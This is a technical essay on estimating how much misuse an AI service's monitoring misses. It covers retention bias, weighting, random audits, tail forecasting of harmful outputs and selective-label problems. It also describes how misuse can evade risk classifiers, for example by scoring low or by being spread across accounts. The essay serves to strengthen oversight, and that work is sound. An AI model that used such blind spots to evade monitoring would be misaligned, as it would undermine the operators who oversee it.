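Weighting can't correct the selection bias in a store that keeps only the k highest-scoring records, because records below the cutoff had an inclusion probability of zero and the sample contains none of them to weight.

No statistical method can determine how much misuse falls below the cutoff from the retained records alone. Suppose two logs are identical above the cutoff, but one has 10 cases of misuse below it and the other has 10,000. Top-k and threshold retention would each keep the same records from both logs, so any estimate based only on those records would be the same for both. If the labels are right, the number of misuse cases retained is a minimum for the whole log.

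The mixed store described earlier, which keeps the day's 900 highest-scoring conversations and a uniform reserve of 100, allows an unbiased estimate. But each conversation below the cutoff has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of selection. If the reserve included one case of misuse from below the cutoff, that case would add 100,000 to the estimate, even though the service really has 100 cases a day.

### What a sample with no positives leaves open

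The same trouble arises with much larger random samples. Take a different log of 10 million records, which an operator splits into two bands by risk score:

| Band | Records | Share reviewed | Reviewed | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 60 | 600 |
| Low | 9,990,000 | 0.01% | 999 | 0 | 0 |

The Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the log is 600 cases. Without the weights, the 60 cases found in 1,999 reviews would give a misuse rate of 3%, or 300,000 cases in the log. For the high band, the estimate of 600 is fairly precise, with a 95% margin of about 140 either way.

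The zero for the low band is another matter. If a share $p$ of the band is misuse, the chance that $n$ random records include no case is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. $3/999$ is about 0.3%, so the low band could hold as many as about 30,000 cases, fifty times the estimate for the high band. To lower that upper limit to 600, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 low-band records without finding a case.

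Finding a single case in the low band would have added 10,000 to the estimate. Suppose the low band contains 1,000 cases, for a true total of 1,600. About 90% of samples would miss all of them, and the operator would report around 600. Most of the other samples would contain exactly one, giving an estimate of around 10,600. The estimates average out to the true total, but hardly any of them is close to it.

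The usual standard error makes this worse because it depends on how much the sampled records vary. The 999 zeros don't vary, so the low band contributes no uncertainty and the 95% interval for the whole log is about 460 to 740. Liu shows a milder form of the problem in a simulated example. With 10,000 sampled items and 6.7 expected positives in the low-risk group, the sample contains five or fewer positives from that group about a third of the time, and the standard error is then at least 9% too small. Sampling by risk makes the problem worse because it draws fewer items from the low-risk group, where positives are already scarce.

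Several standard intervals avoid a standard error of zero by adding a few imaginary positives and negatives to the data. When events are rare, even a few added positives can make the estimate far too high. Liu found that a stratified version of the Wilson interval, in which the additions to each band depend on the width of the overall interval, worked well for YouTube. But no interval can replace the missing information, and one that reflects the uncertainty in the low band above must extend into the tens of thousands.

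### Effective sample size

Unequal weights waste part of a sample. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the waste with an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would be about as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

If all the weights are equal, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of records. In the two-band example, 1,000 reviewed records have a weight of 10 and 999 have a weight of 10,000, which gives an effective size of about 1,001 from 1,999 reviews. An operator estimating average conversation length would learn almost nothing from the high-band reviews, since that band is a thousandth of the log.

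Kish's formula assumes that what the analyst measures is unrelated to the weights. Misuse is related to them if the risk score works at all, so the figure of 1,001 doesn't fairly reflect how well the design estimates misuse. Applying the formula to the positives alone is more informative. The 60 cases from the high band have equal weights, so their effective size is 60. If reviewers then found one case in the low band, the effective size of all 61 would be about 1.1, and that one record would almost entirely determine the estimate.

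This is a useful check on any published prevalence estimate, because the number of positives alone can make an estimate look reliable even when one or two of them carry nearly all the weight in it.

### Sampling by the square root of risk

How should an operator set the inclusion probabilities if it wants the most precise count? Assume that it selects each record independently. Each term in the Horvitz–Thompson sum then adds its own variance, and since $y_i$ is either 0 or 1,

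$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat T) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i} - 1\right)$$

The operator doesn't know $y_i$ before review, so it uses $g_i$, the chance that a record with that risk score is positive. The task is then to minimise $\sum g_i/\pi_i$ while keeping $\sum \pi_i$ equal to the review budget. Moving a little of the budget from one record to another can't help once $g_i/\pi_i^2$ is the same for every record, which means

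$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{g_i}$$

A record that is 100 times as likely to be misuse should have ten times the chance of selection. Liu derives the same rule for YouTube. (Where it gives a probability above 1, the operator simply takes the record and shares out the rest of the budget.)

It might seem more natural to sample in proportion to $g_i$ itself, but this is no better than ignoring the score. Substituting $\pi_i = n g_i / \sum g$ into $\sum g_i/\pi_i$ gives $N\sum g/n$, exactly what uniform sampling gives. The hypothetical service, with 90 cases among 10,090 flagged conversations, 10 among the rest and 1,000 reviews a day, shows how this happens:

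| Chance of selection | Reviews of flagged conversations | Standard deviation of the daily estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Proportional to risk | 900 | about 1,000 |
| Proportional to square root of risk | 87 | about 346 |

Sampling in proportion to risk estimates the number of flagged cases well, but gives each of the ten hidden cases a weight of 100,000. The square-root rule gives the same 87 slots as the earlier Neyman allocation and reduces the variance to about an eighth of that under risk-proportional sampling.

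That is still a poor daily estimate of a true count of 100. If traffic stayed the same, the operator could average over many days, but reducing the 95% margin of error to 20% would take about 1,200 days, compared with 10,000 under uniform sampling. Liu's rule of thumb is that a relative error of 20% takes roughly 100 positives. A uniform sample of this log finds one every hundred days, so the rule also gives about 10,000 days. For misuse this rare, a better score or a much bigger review budget matters more than the exact allocation.

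The rule is also somewhat circular, because it depends on how much misuse the low band contains, which the reviews are meant to estimate. With 1,999 reviews in the two-band example, the best number of high-band reviews is about 48 if the low band has 1,000 cases and about 393 if it has 10. The 999 low-band reviews that found nothing can't distinguish between those two counts.

Estimates from past data can also be wrong. If an operator sorts old labels into score ranges and one range has no positives, the estimate of $g$ for that range is zero. The rule then stops sampling that range and misses any misuse in it, just as top-k retention misses misuse with low scores. Liu mentions fitting a smooth curve through the old labels, which extends the rate from high scores down to low ones. But people who misuse the system may learn to produce material that the classifier scores low, which changes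 the true rate.

The safer remedy is to give every record a minimum chance of selection. Liu describes a method for this, called defensive importance sampling, that draws a fraction $\lambda$ of the sample uniformly at random and the rest according to the estimated optimum. No record's weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$ times its weight in a uniform sample of the same size. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and the hypothetical service's 1,000 reviews, the largest possible weight is 50,000. Because $\lambda$ is typically between 0.1 and 0.5, an operator may well spend half its measurement budget on conversations chosen regardless of risk.

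### A weighted count of translation errors

A study of machine translation shows the method working where errors are fairly common. For *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) had three language models each translate 15,493 passages of Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhist scripture. He ranked the 46,479 translations by a preliminary risk score, took all of the top 500, and drew 500 from each of five lower bands. A panel of three other language models labelled the errors by majority vote.

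| Band | Translations | Labelled | Major errors | Estimated major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 4.6% | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 1.8% | 167 |

In the labelled set, 6.9% of translations had a major error. Weighting each band by its real size lowers the estimate to 2.9% (95% interval 2.3% to 3.5%), or about 1,363 errors in all. The top 500 translations had by far the highest error rate but contained only about a tenth of the errors, while the bottom 80% contained about 60%.

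The weights here are mild, from 1 to about 18.6, and the effective sample size is about 2,550 out of 3,000. The lowest band still contained nine major errors among 500 labelled items. A sample of that size from the lowest band of a misuse log would almost certainly contain no misuse, since the 2.9% prevalence here is about 2,900 times the base rate assumed for the hypothetical service. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the panel. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 items himself as a check, but he chose them to test difficult cases, so they can't be used to estimate prevalence separately.

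### Adding predictions to a random audit

The estimators so far use the score to choose records and then forget about it. An operator can get more out of it by predicting every record's label and using a random audit to correct the predictions. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, apply this approach, augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW), to the success rates of AI agents. In the notation used here, the estimate is

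$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - m_i)\right]$$

where $m_i$ is the predicted label for run $i$, $y_i$ is the true label, and $R_i$ is 1 if a person audited the run and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a language-model judge marks 70 of 100 runs as successes. A person audits ten of the 100 runs at random and finds two failures that the judge marked as successes, but no successes that it marked as failures. Each audited run represents ten runs, so we subtract 20 from the judge's 70 successes and estimate a success rate of 50%.

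The estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are bad. The average of $R_i/\pi_i$ is 1, so the prediction $m_i$ cancels on average and leaves the label $y_i$. This works only if the prediction for a run doesn't use that run's own audit label. Analysts usually ensure this by cross-fitting, which means splitting the runs into groups and predicting each group with a model fitted to the others.

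A random audit is useful even when someone has already measured the judge's error rates, because those rates can change with the material. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, which they didn't rerun, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest agent runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that tends to produce long runs would therefore look worse than it is, and a single correction factor wouldn't fix that.

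Their simulation divided runs into 48 types by length, task and use of tools. Correcting the judge separately for each type, with labels from an older calibration set, gave an average error in the estimated success rate of 0.188 with 600 labels and 0.077 with 4,800. Auditing a random 12% of the runs under evaluation gave an error of 0.018 to 0.020. They don't report how many runs were in that 12%, so it isn't clear which approach needed more labels. The main results are simulated or partly simulated, and they haven't yet tested the method on real agents with live judges.

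The method carries over to misuse logs better than its reported accuracy does. An average error of 0.018 is small for a success rate near one half, but it is 1,800 times the prevalence in the hypothetical log. Predictions also help much less when positives are rare. With independent selection and accurate predictions, AIPW multiplies each record's expected contribution to the variance by $1 - g_i$. In a band where 6% of records are misuse, that reduces the contribution by 6%. In the low band the reduction is practically zero, because the predicted probability of misuse is near zero and any case found there still enters with nearly its full weight. The reduction is large only for records whose predicted probability of misuse is close to 1.

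Ameur and colleagues also choose whom to audit by a rule with a floor:

$$\pi_i = \min\{1,\ \max\{\pi_{\min},\ \lambda\sqrt{m_i(1-m_i)}\}\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that sets the size of the audit. When $m_i$ is small, the square root is almost $\sqrt{m_i}$, so this reduces to the square-root rule. Allocation matters far more when positives are rare and concentrated, as in the hypothetical log. Uniform auditing there has about eight times the variance of the best possible allocation, compared with only about 8% more in the paper's simulation.

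Ameur and colleagues warn that ordinary 95% confidence intervals are valid only for a single look at the data, which matters to anyone monitoring a prevalence dashboard. When they recomputed the intervals after every one of 3,000 simulated runs, the intervals contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of trials. A confidence sequence, a wider interval that allows for constant checking, did so in 99.5%. Its guarantee requires the true rate to stay fixed, which the rate of live misuse probably doesn't.

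AIPW requires a prediction for every record, including those the operator dropped. Ten million scores at four bytes each take 40 megabytes, so the operator has little reason to delete the scores along with the records.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A different approach is to estimate the extremes of a large collection from those of a small one. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows.

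Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from a set of test queries. For each query they measure an elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory allows three shapes for the upper tail of query scores. The method assumes the Gumbel shape, under which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ falls linearly, as $a\psi + b$. It fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to higher ones.

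Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ by the same factor, where $p$ is the top query's elicitation probability. Suppose $p$ is $10^{-6}$ for the top query in a hundred and $10^{-4}$ for the top query in a thousand. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so $p$ is about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, for the top query in ten thousand. For the top query in a hundred thousand, $p$ is about 1.7%, and the test set may not contain any query with a probability that high.

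To study misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts of the worst query's probability were this accurate, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, instead of just the highest, underestimated 72% of the time. An error of up to a factor of ten is large, but such a forecast can still be enough to decide whether a failure is likely in the first week of release or improbable in a year.

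Several 2026 papers estimate tail probabilities by other means. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to answer a given query harmfully. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This applies the Hansen–Hurwitz idea to answers instead of records. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It is useful because small samples can miss rare harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful queries harmfully when they sampled one answer to each, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

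The estimates also predicted the worst case on unseen queries well. However, the unseen queries came from a random split of 7,725 paraphrases of 309 originals. The data used for the prediction therefore probably included other paraphrases of many of the same originals, and new kinds of request would be a harder test.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into steps. They keep the most extreme prompts from a random set, generate similar ones, and repeat the process, then multiply the conditional probabilities of the steps. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of four steps, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. They apply this method to needlessly long or repetitive answers, using artificial prompts generated with the help of a second model. Their results depend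 on which second model they use, and they state that their probabilities aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

These estimators can be badly wrong even in much simpler settings. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared methods for estimating how often a small model would pick a particular token. Searching for inputs that produce the token worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal numbers, and both beat plain sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, the search methods often return exactly zero, while the strongest earlier extrapolation method tends to overestimate. The paper suggests that the overestimate may be preferable for a cautious safety audit. An operator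 with an empty low band has a similar choice between reporting zero and reporting the rule-of-three ceiling.

In all five papers, the researchers sample from a model or from a distribution of queries they control, so they can generate another 10,000 answers whenever they need them. A deployment log contains one answer to each request, and users chose what to ask. A risk score describes that single conversation, not the chance that the model would misbehave if someone asked again. Jones and colleagues suggest using their method to monitor live traffic by tracking the highest elicitation probability. The operator would then have to estimate that probability for real queries, possibly by sampling many answers to each.

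An operator could fit the same kind of line to logged risk scores if three conditions held. The traffic and the probe would have to stay the same over the forecast period, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when either changes. The highest scores would have to come from roughly independent users, since 5,000 near-copies of one attack would dominate the fit. The scores would also need enough resolution at the top. If the probe rounds thousands of records to 1.000, there is no tail to fit, so the operator should save the input to the sigmoid function instead of its output.

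If these conditions held, a top-k store would be nearly ideal for the fit, which needs only the highest scores and the number of records in the log. The fit could help an operator predict how many records will cross a threshold next month, or how extreme next year's highest score will be. To estimate the number of misuse cases from these predictions, the operator would also need labels showing what share of records at those scores are misuse. The line extends upward from the highest scores, so it doesn't estimate how many cases fall below the cutoff.

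## How selection biases what is learned from the kept records

Operators use reviewers' labels on kept records to count misuse, evaluate the current classifier, train the next one and decide, based on past finds, where reviewers should look next. All of these uses can go wrong even if every label is correct, because the labelled records are not representative of the whole log.

### High scores overstate risk

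Suppose that a conversation's risk score $s$ is its true risk $t$ plus noise, meaning the probe's error on that conversation. Suppose also that risk and noise are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with an average of zero. The average true risk of conversations with score $s$ is then

$$E[t \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of true risk and $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, conversations selected at a score of 4 have an average true risk of only 2. A true risk of 4 with no noise also gives a score of 4, but a risk of 2 with noise of 2 is about 55 times as common if both variances are 1, because neither value is very unusual.

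Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and top-k retention makes it severe. With both variances at 1, the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations out of 10 million would have an average score of about 5.6 and an average true risk of about 2.8. (Researchers who interpret a neuron from its highest-activating examples run a related risk.)

A probe makes the same error each time it scores the same text, so rerunning it doesn't reveal the problem. The drop appears when the same users return with new conversations. Suppose an operator warns the users behind those 1,000 conversations, and a week later their average score has halved. If each user's true risk is stable and the noise is new each week, the score would drop by that much even if the warning had no effect. To find out whether warnings work, the operator has to choose at random which users to warn first and compare them with the rest.

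An operator can also shrink the scores using the fraction in the formula. If two probes have equally large but independent errors, the correlation between their scores estimates that fraction. Probes trained on the same data tend to share errors, which makes the correlation too high and the shrinkage too small.

The normal distribution is a convenient assumption here. The top scores need little shrinkage if a few conversations are truly extreme and the noise is mild, but they may be mostly noise if corrupted text or unusual languages sometimes produce extreme scores. The operator can find out which case applies only by labeling high-scoring records. A calibrated score already includes the right amount of shrinkage.

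### Misses that nobody looks for

Medical researchers have long known that a test looks better than it is if doctors mostly check the patients who tested positive, a problem they call verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a made-up example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and some then have a biopsy, which settles the diagnosis.

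| Scan result | People | Biopsies | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as those with one. That gives about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans, so recall is about 57%. The share of healthy people whom the scan correctly cleared rises from 58% to 91%. This is inverse-probability weighting again, with inclusion probabilities of 75% and 10%.

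If reviewers on the hypothetical service read 1,000 flagged conversations and nothing else, all nine or so cases they find will be flagged, so the apparent recall will be 100% even if the classifier missed 10,000 cases. The precision of 0.9% is still right. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision stays unbiased as long as the test result alone decides who gets checked, but not if other information about the patient also affects that decision.

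Verification bias is easy to miss. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from the late 1970s in which 26% had the bias without their authors recognising it, and a later review of 112 studies that found it in 54%.

Correcting recall is harder than the formula suggests, because the result depends on a handful of misses. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening programme of 5,000 people, a tenth of them ill, in which doctors checked 10% of the participants and favoured those with high test results. The true AUROC was 0.750, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. A study of only 100 people that checked all of them would be about as precise.

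The problem is far worse in a misuse log. Suppose the operator adds 1,000 random reviews of unflagged conversations. The sample will almost certainly contain no misuse, which makes the corrected recall 100%. If it contains one case, that case represents about 9,990 cases, and the corrected recall falls to 0.9%. No possible result of this audit is close to the true recall of 90%.

Outside reports can at least set an upper limit on recall. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, divides the number of violations a platform correctly removed by that number plus the confirmed reports of violations it left up. With 90 correct removals and 30 confirmed misses, recall can be at most 75%. The platform has to count removals by every system that handles the same material. If another system correctly removed 60 more, the limit is 83%, and the 75% figure would be wrong.

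A modest random sample works well where violations are common. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that human reviewers judged 27 of 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky unsafe. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled six of the 27, a recall of 22%, and none of the safe posts. All six were among the ten unsafe posts of the kinds its automatic labels cover, and it had labelled none of the other 17. With only 27 unsafe posts, the recall could plausibly be from about 11% to 41%, but even 41% is far below what a review of labelled posts alone would suggest.

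### When reviewers know something the classifier doesn't

The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that the score is the only reason for review, but reviewers often also look at a conversation because of a customer's complaint, a tip from another company or the account's history. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), describes a similar difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge grants release, and the judge may have acted on something that was never recorded. One of the paper's ideas is to start from the most lenient judges, because they leave the fewest outcomes unknown.

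Selection of this sort can reverse a real relationship. Suppose that in a month the hypothetical service's reviewers read 30,000 flagged conversations, of which about 270 are misuse, and 100 unflagged ones identified by outside tips, of which 40 are misuse. Unflagged conversations are then about 44 times as likely to be misuse as flagged ones in the labelled set, even though flagged conversations are about 9,000 times as likely to be misuse as unflagged ones in the log. A new classifier trained on the labelled set could learn that harmless-looking conversations are more likely to be misuse.

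Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found what may be a real case of this in heart medicine. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram (ECG) whether a patient would need a stent or bypass surgery. Only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart examination had labels. The models did well among those patients, with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. But when they were tested on serious heart trouble within 30 days among patients who had not had the examination, their AUROCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

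The researchers' explanation is that some heart disease doesn't show on an ECG. Doctors rarely send someone with a normal ECG for the invasive test unless the symptoms worry them, so the tested patients with normal ECGs are unusually ill. The comparison is imperfect because the untested patients have no diagnosis, so the researchers had to use a different outcome for them. But models trained on types of heart attack that do show on an ECG reached 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, fell to 0.310. The change of outcome alone probably wouldn't produce that difference.

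An activation probe would not detect misuse that leaves no trace in a single conversation, such as an attack split across many accounts. The operator should therefore save the reason each record was reviewed along with its label. It can then exclude cases that only a tip could reveal from the probe's training set and count them separately when measuring recall.

Statistical adjustment can correct for selection bias only within limits. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only if selection is random given the recorded information and every kind of record has some chance of being labelled. If the person selecting saw information that was not recorded, the paper offers only partial answers, for particular ways of scoring errors. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski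 and Chouldechova warn that standard adjustments often fail even when all the information used in selection is recorded. For instance, if reviewers always skip conversations framed as fiction, there are no labelled examples of them to weight more heavily.

### Training the next classifier on selected records

In active learning, developers tend to choose difficult or unusual records to label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that the average error on such records is a biased estimate of the average error on the whole pool, and that it usually makes the classifier look worse than it is. Of the 15 most-cited papers they checked on active learning for images with neural networks, only two mentioned this bias, and neither corrected it.

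Their correction gives the $m$-th labelled record the weight

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool, $M$ is the number of records labelled in all, and $q_m$ is the probability of choosing that record next, given the ones already chosen. The product $(N-m+1)\,q_m$ is how many times likelier the choice was than under uniform sampling. If the pool is much larger than the labelled set, the weight is close to one divided by that number, so a record with 50 times the usual chance gets a weight of about 0.02.

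If the hypothetical operator labels a random 1,000 flagged and a random 1,000 unflagged conversations, the weights are about 0.002 for flagged conversations and 2 for unflagged. Without these weights, the nine or so misuse cases make up 0.45% of the training set, about 450 times the true base rate. A classifier trained on the unweighted set may rank conversations well, but its probabilities will be far too high.

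Farquhar and colleagues found that using the weights in training improved simple linear regression but could slightly harm neural networks. In image classifiers with about 80,000 parameters, the weights removed the bias from the error estimates, but training with them gave slightly worse results or no improvement. A large network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its error on them look too low. Choosing hard examples makes the error look too high, so the two biases partly cancel.

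An activation probe is linear, but it may have thousands of parameters and only a couple of thousand labelled examples. It could then fit almost any set of labels perfectly, so the neural-network result may be the better guide. Farquhar and colleagues did not test probes or anything this rare. For evaluation, they advise using the corrective weights to measure a trained model, since this has little downside and usually helps.

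Like the prevalence estimates, the correction works only if every record has some chance of selection. Occasionally picking a record uniformly at random ensures this. Otherwise, the estimate of average error leaves out the contribution of records that had no chance of selection. If a classifier is tested only on the records it scored highest, for example, the estimate leaves out every case it missed by giving it a low score.

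### Attention that returns to the same places

Retraining on selected records can also change which records are selected next. If reviewers find misuse mainly where they look, and the operator then sends them where they found it, a small difference in how much review each area gets can grow until one area gets all of it. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study this feedback using an urn model from probability theory in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*.

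The urn holds red and black balls, which stand for crimes found in the past in two areas. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends a police officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes in. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of visits to each area settles at a random value whose distribution depends on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split between the areas is equally likely. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the area with the higher rate tends to 100%.

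Always going to the 11% area finds the most crime if crime rates never change. But the records will then contain no crime from the other area, and nobody will notice if its rate rises to 30%. The same could happen with two attack techniques that are almost equally common. An operator that retrains its detector on the attacks it finds would get steadily better at detecting one technique and collect no new examples of the other.

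*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, and all the accepted applicants have good outcomes. Retraining on them pushes the model's single parameter to its highest allowed value, because their data never provides evidence for a lower one.

Reports from outside the selection process weaken the feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues ran their urn model with estimated drug-crime rates for two areas of Oakland, where 56.7% of police visits should go to the area with more crime. When the model counted only crimes that police found, nearly all visits ended up going to that area. When residents' reports counted equally with crimes found by police, the area's share was about 60% by their formula. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which they rarely do, and neighbours don't report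 what a person asks an AI model.

The remedy is to discount finds more heavily in areas that are visited more often. If one of two areas gets 90% of the visits, the operator discards 90% of the finds from that area and 10% of those from the other. Alternatively, the operator can weight each find in inverse proportion to its area's visit rate. With this correction, the simulated urns settled near the true shares. The correction also worked for an existing policing program, although the program's predictions stayed noisy.

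Loops like this can be missed when coverage figures are high. In *High-Coverage Blind Spots in Online Abuse Monitoring* (2026), a watch list of the 25 accounts with the most past flags covered 75.6% of all flagged replies. A list of the same length chosen by the proportion of replies flagged had a flagging rate 1.86 times as high on held-out data. Ranking accounts by number of flags can leave out smaller accounts that draw a much higher proportion of abuse.

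### Feedback from users

Users also select records when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Few do, and dissatisfied users are more likely to. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system where the estimated share of good answers was 34% based on raw feedback and 83% after correction. The figures come from a 2025 technical disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% is itself the output of a correction method, so the case is better evidence that the two estimates can differ widely than of which one is right.

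Statisticians describe such data as missing not at random, because whether a label exists depends on what the label would have been. Suppose 1,000 conversations on one topic receive 35 thumbs-up and 65 thumbs-down. If all users respond at a rate of 10%, then 35% of the answers were good. If 5% of satisfied users and about 22% of dissatisfied users respond, then 70% were good. Both cases produce the same counts, so even a million more conversations with the same proportions wouldn't show which is correct.

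Morandi and Viswanathan tested several corrections on a public dataset of answers that GPT-4 had graded. They treated the grades as the truth and simulated biased feedback.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| Truth, by GPT-4's grades | 62.5% |
| Plain average of the feedback | 26.2% |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% |
| Model with assumptions about response rates | 54.8% |

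The weighting fails because it estimates each user's inclusion probability from the topic's average response rate, but satisfied and dissatisfied users on the same topic have different chances of responding. The last method assumes that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. Its 95% interval was wide, from 37.6% to 72.0%, but intervals made this way contained the true value in all 50 further simulations.

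The method succeeded partly because the simulation drew the basic response rates evenly from between 2% and 12%, a range whose average is exactly the 7% that the method assumes. When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the assumption was wrong and the method missed by 12.5 points, while simple weighting missed by 0.2. An operator could check its assumptions by having people grade a small random set of conversations.

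User reports miss almost all misuse, because someone who got working malware has no reason to report the conversation and may well give it a thumbs-up.

### What known inclusion probabilities leave uncorrected

When the operator draws the sample and records the selection probabilities, weighting removes verification bias, corrects error estimates from active learning and stops reviewers' past attention from counting as evidence. It doesn't make a single high score more trustworthy, because regression to the mean comes from the probe's errors. Some other errors also remain even with perfect weighting.

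Records that never entered the log have an inclusion probability of zero. A logging failure during an attack, a product that doesn't send its traffic to the log, or a customer whose contract forbids logging can leave a gap. The weighted estimate then misrepresents the service, even though it describes the log correctly. Request counts, which don't require any content, can at least show how much traffic is missing.

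Weighting can't correct for violations that reviewers fail to recognise either. If they recognise 60% of the misuse they read, a perfectly weighted count of 100 true cases will average 60. The shortfall is probably greatest for new techniques and for attacks spread across conversations that each look innocent.

A language model used as a reviewer may miss the same things as the system it checks. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) faced this problem in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, where they used one language model to find mistakes made by another that removes references to race from police reports. They corrected the checking model's results with human labels on a small stratified random sample, much as AIPW corrects predictions with a random audit. On a misuse log, this correction would still miss any kind of misuse that the human labelers also miss.

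### Whether to review random low-score records

Most of these remedies need at least some labels from records that the classifier scores as low-risk. Without those labels, an operator can't estimate recall, discover that a whole category of misuse scores near zero, or tell whether the misuse it finds reflects what users do or where reviewers look. This is a good argument for using part of the review budget on random low-score records.

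The argument against reviewing randomly chosen low-score conversations is that a review usually finds nothing and exposes an innocent user's data. If the hypothetical service used 100 of its 1,000 daily reviews this way, it would take about 27 years on average to find one case of misuse. The same number of reviews would find about 325 cases a year among flagged conversations. People also tell AI models about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and an operator that reads a randomly chosen conversation can't justify doing so by anything the user did.

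The first part of this reply is hard to answer for very rare misuse. After a year, the reserve would have covered 36,500 unflagged conversations, very likely without turning up any such misuse. By the rule of three, the operator could then conclude only that the classifier misses fewer than about 820 cases a day, which puts its recall above roughly 10%. The operator could detect a classifier that had failed almost completely, but couldn't distinguish 90% recall from 50%.

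The privacy argument against the reserve is weaker if the total number of reviews stays the same. About 99 of every 100 flagged conversations on this service are also harmless, so moving 100 daily reviews to the reserve exposes roughly one more innocent user a day. Reviewing only flagged conversations also repeatedly exposes the same people, such as security researchers and novelists whose work resembles misuse. However, a flag gives a reason for reading that particular conversation, which many users would probably accept more readily than random selection.

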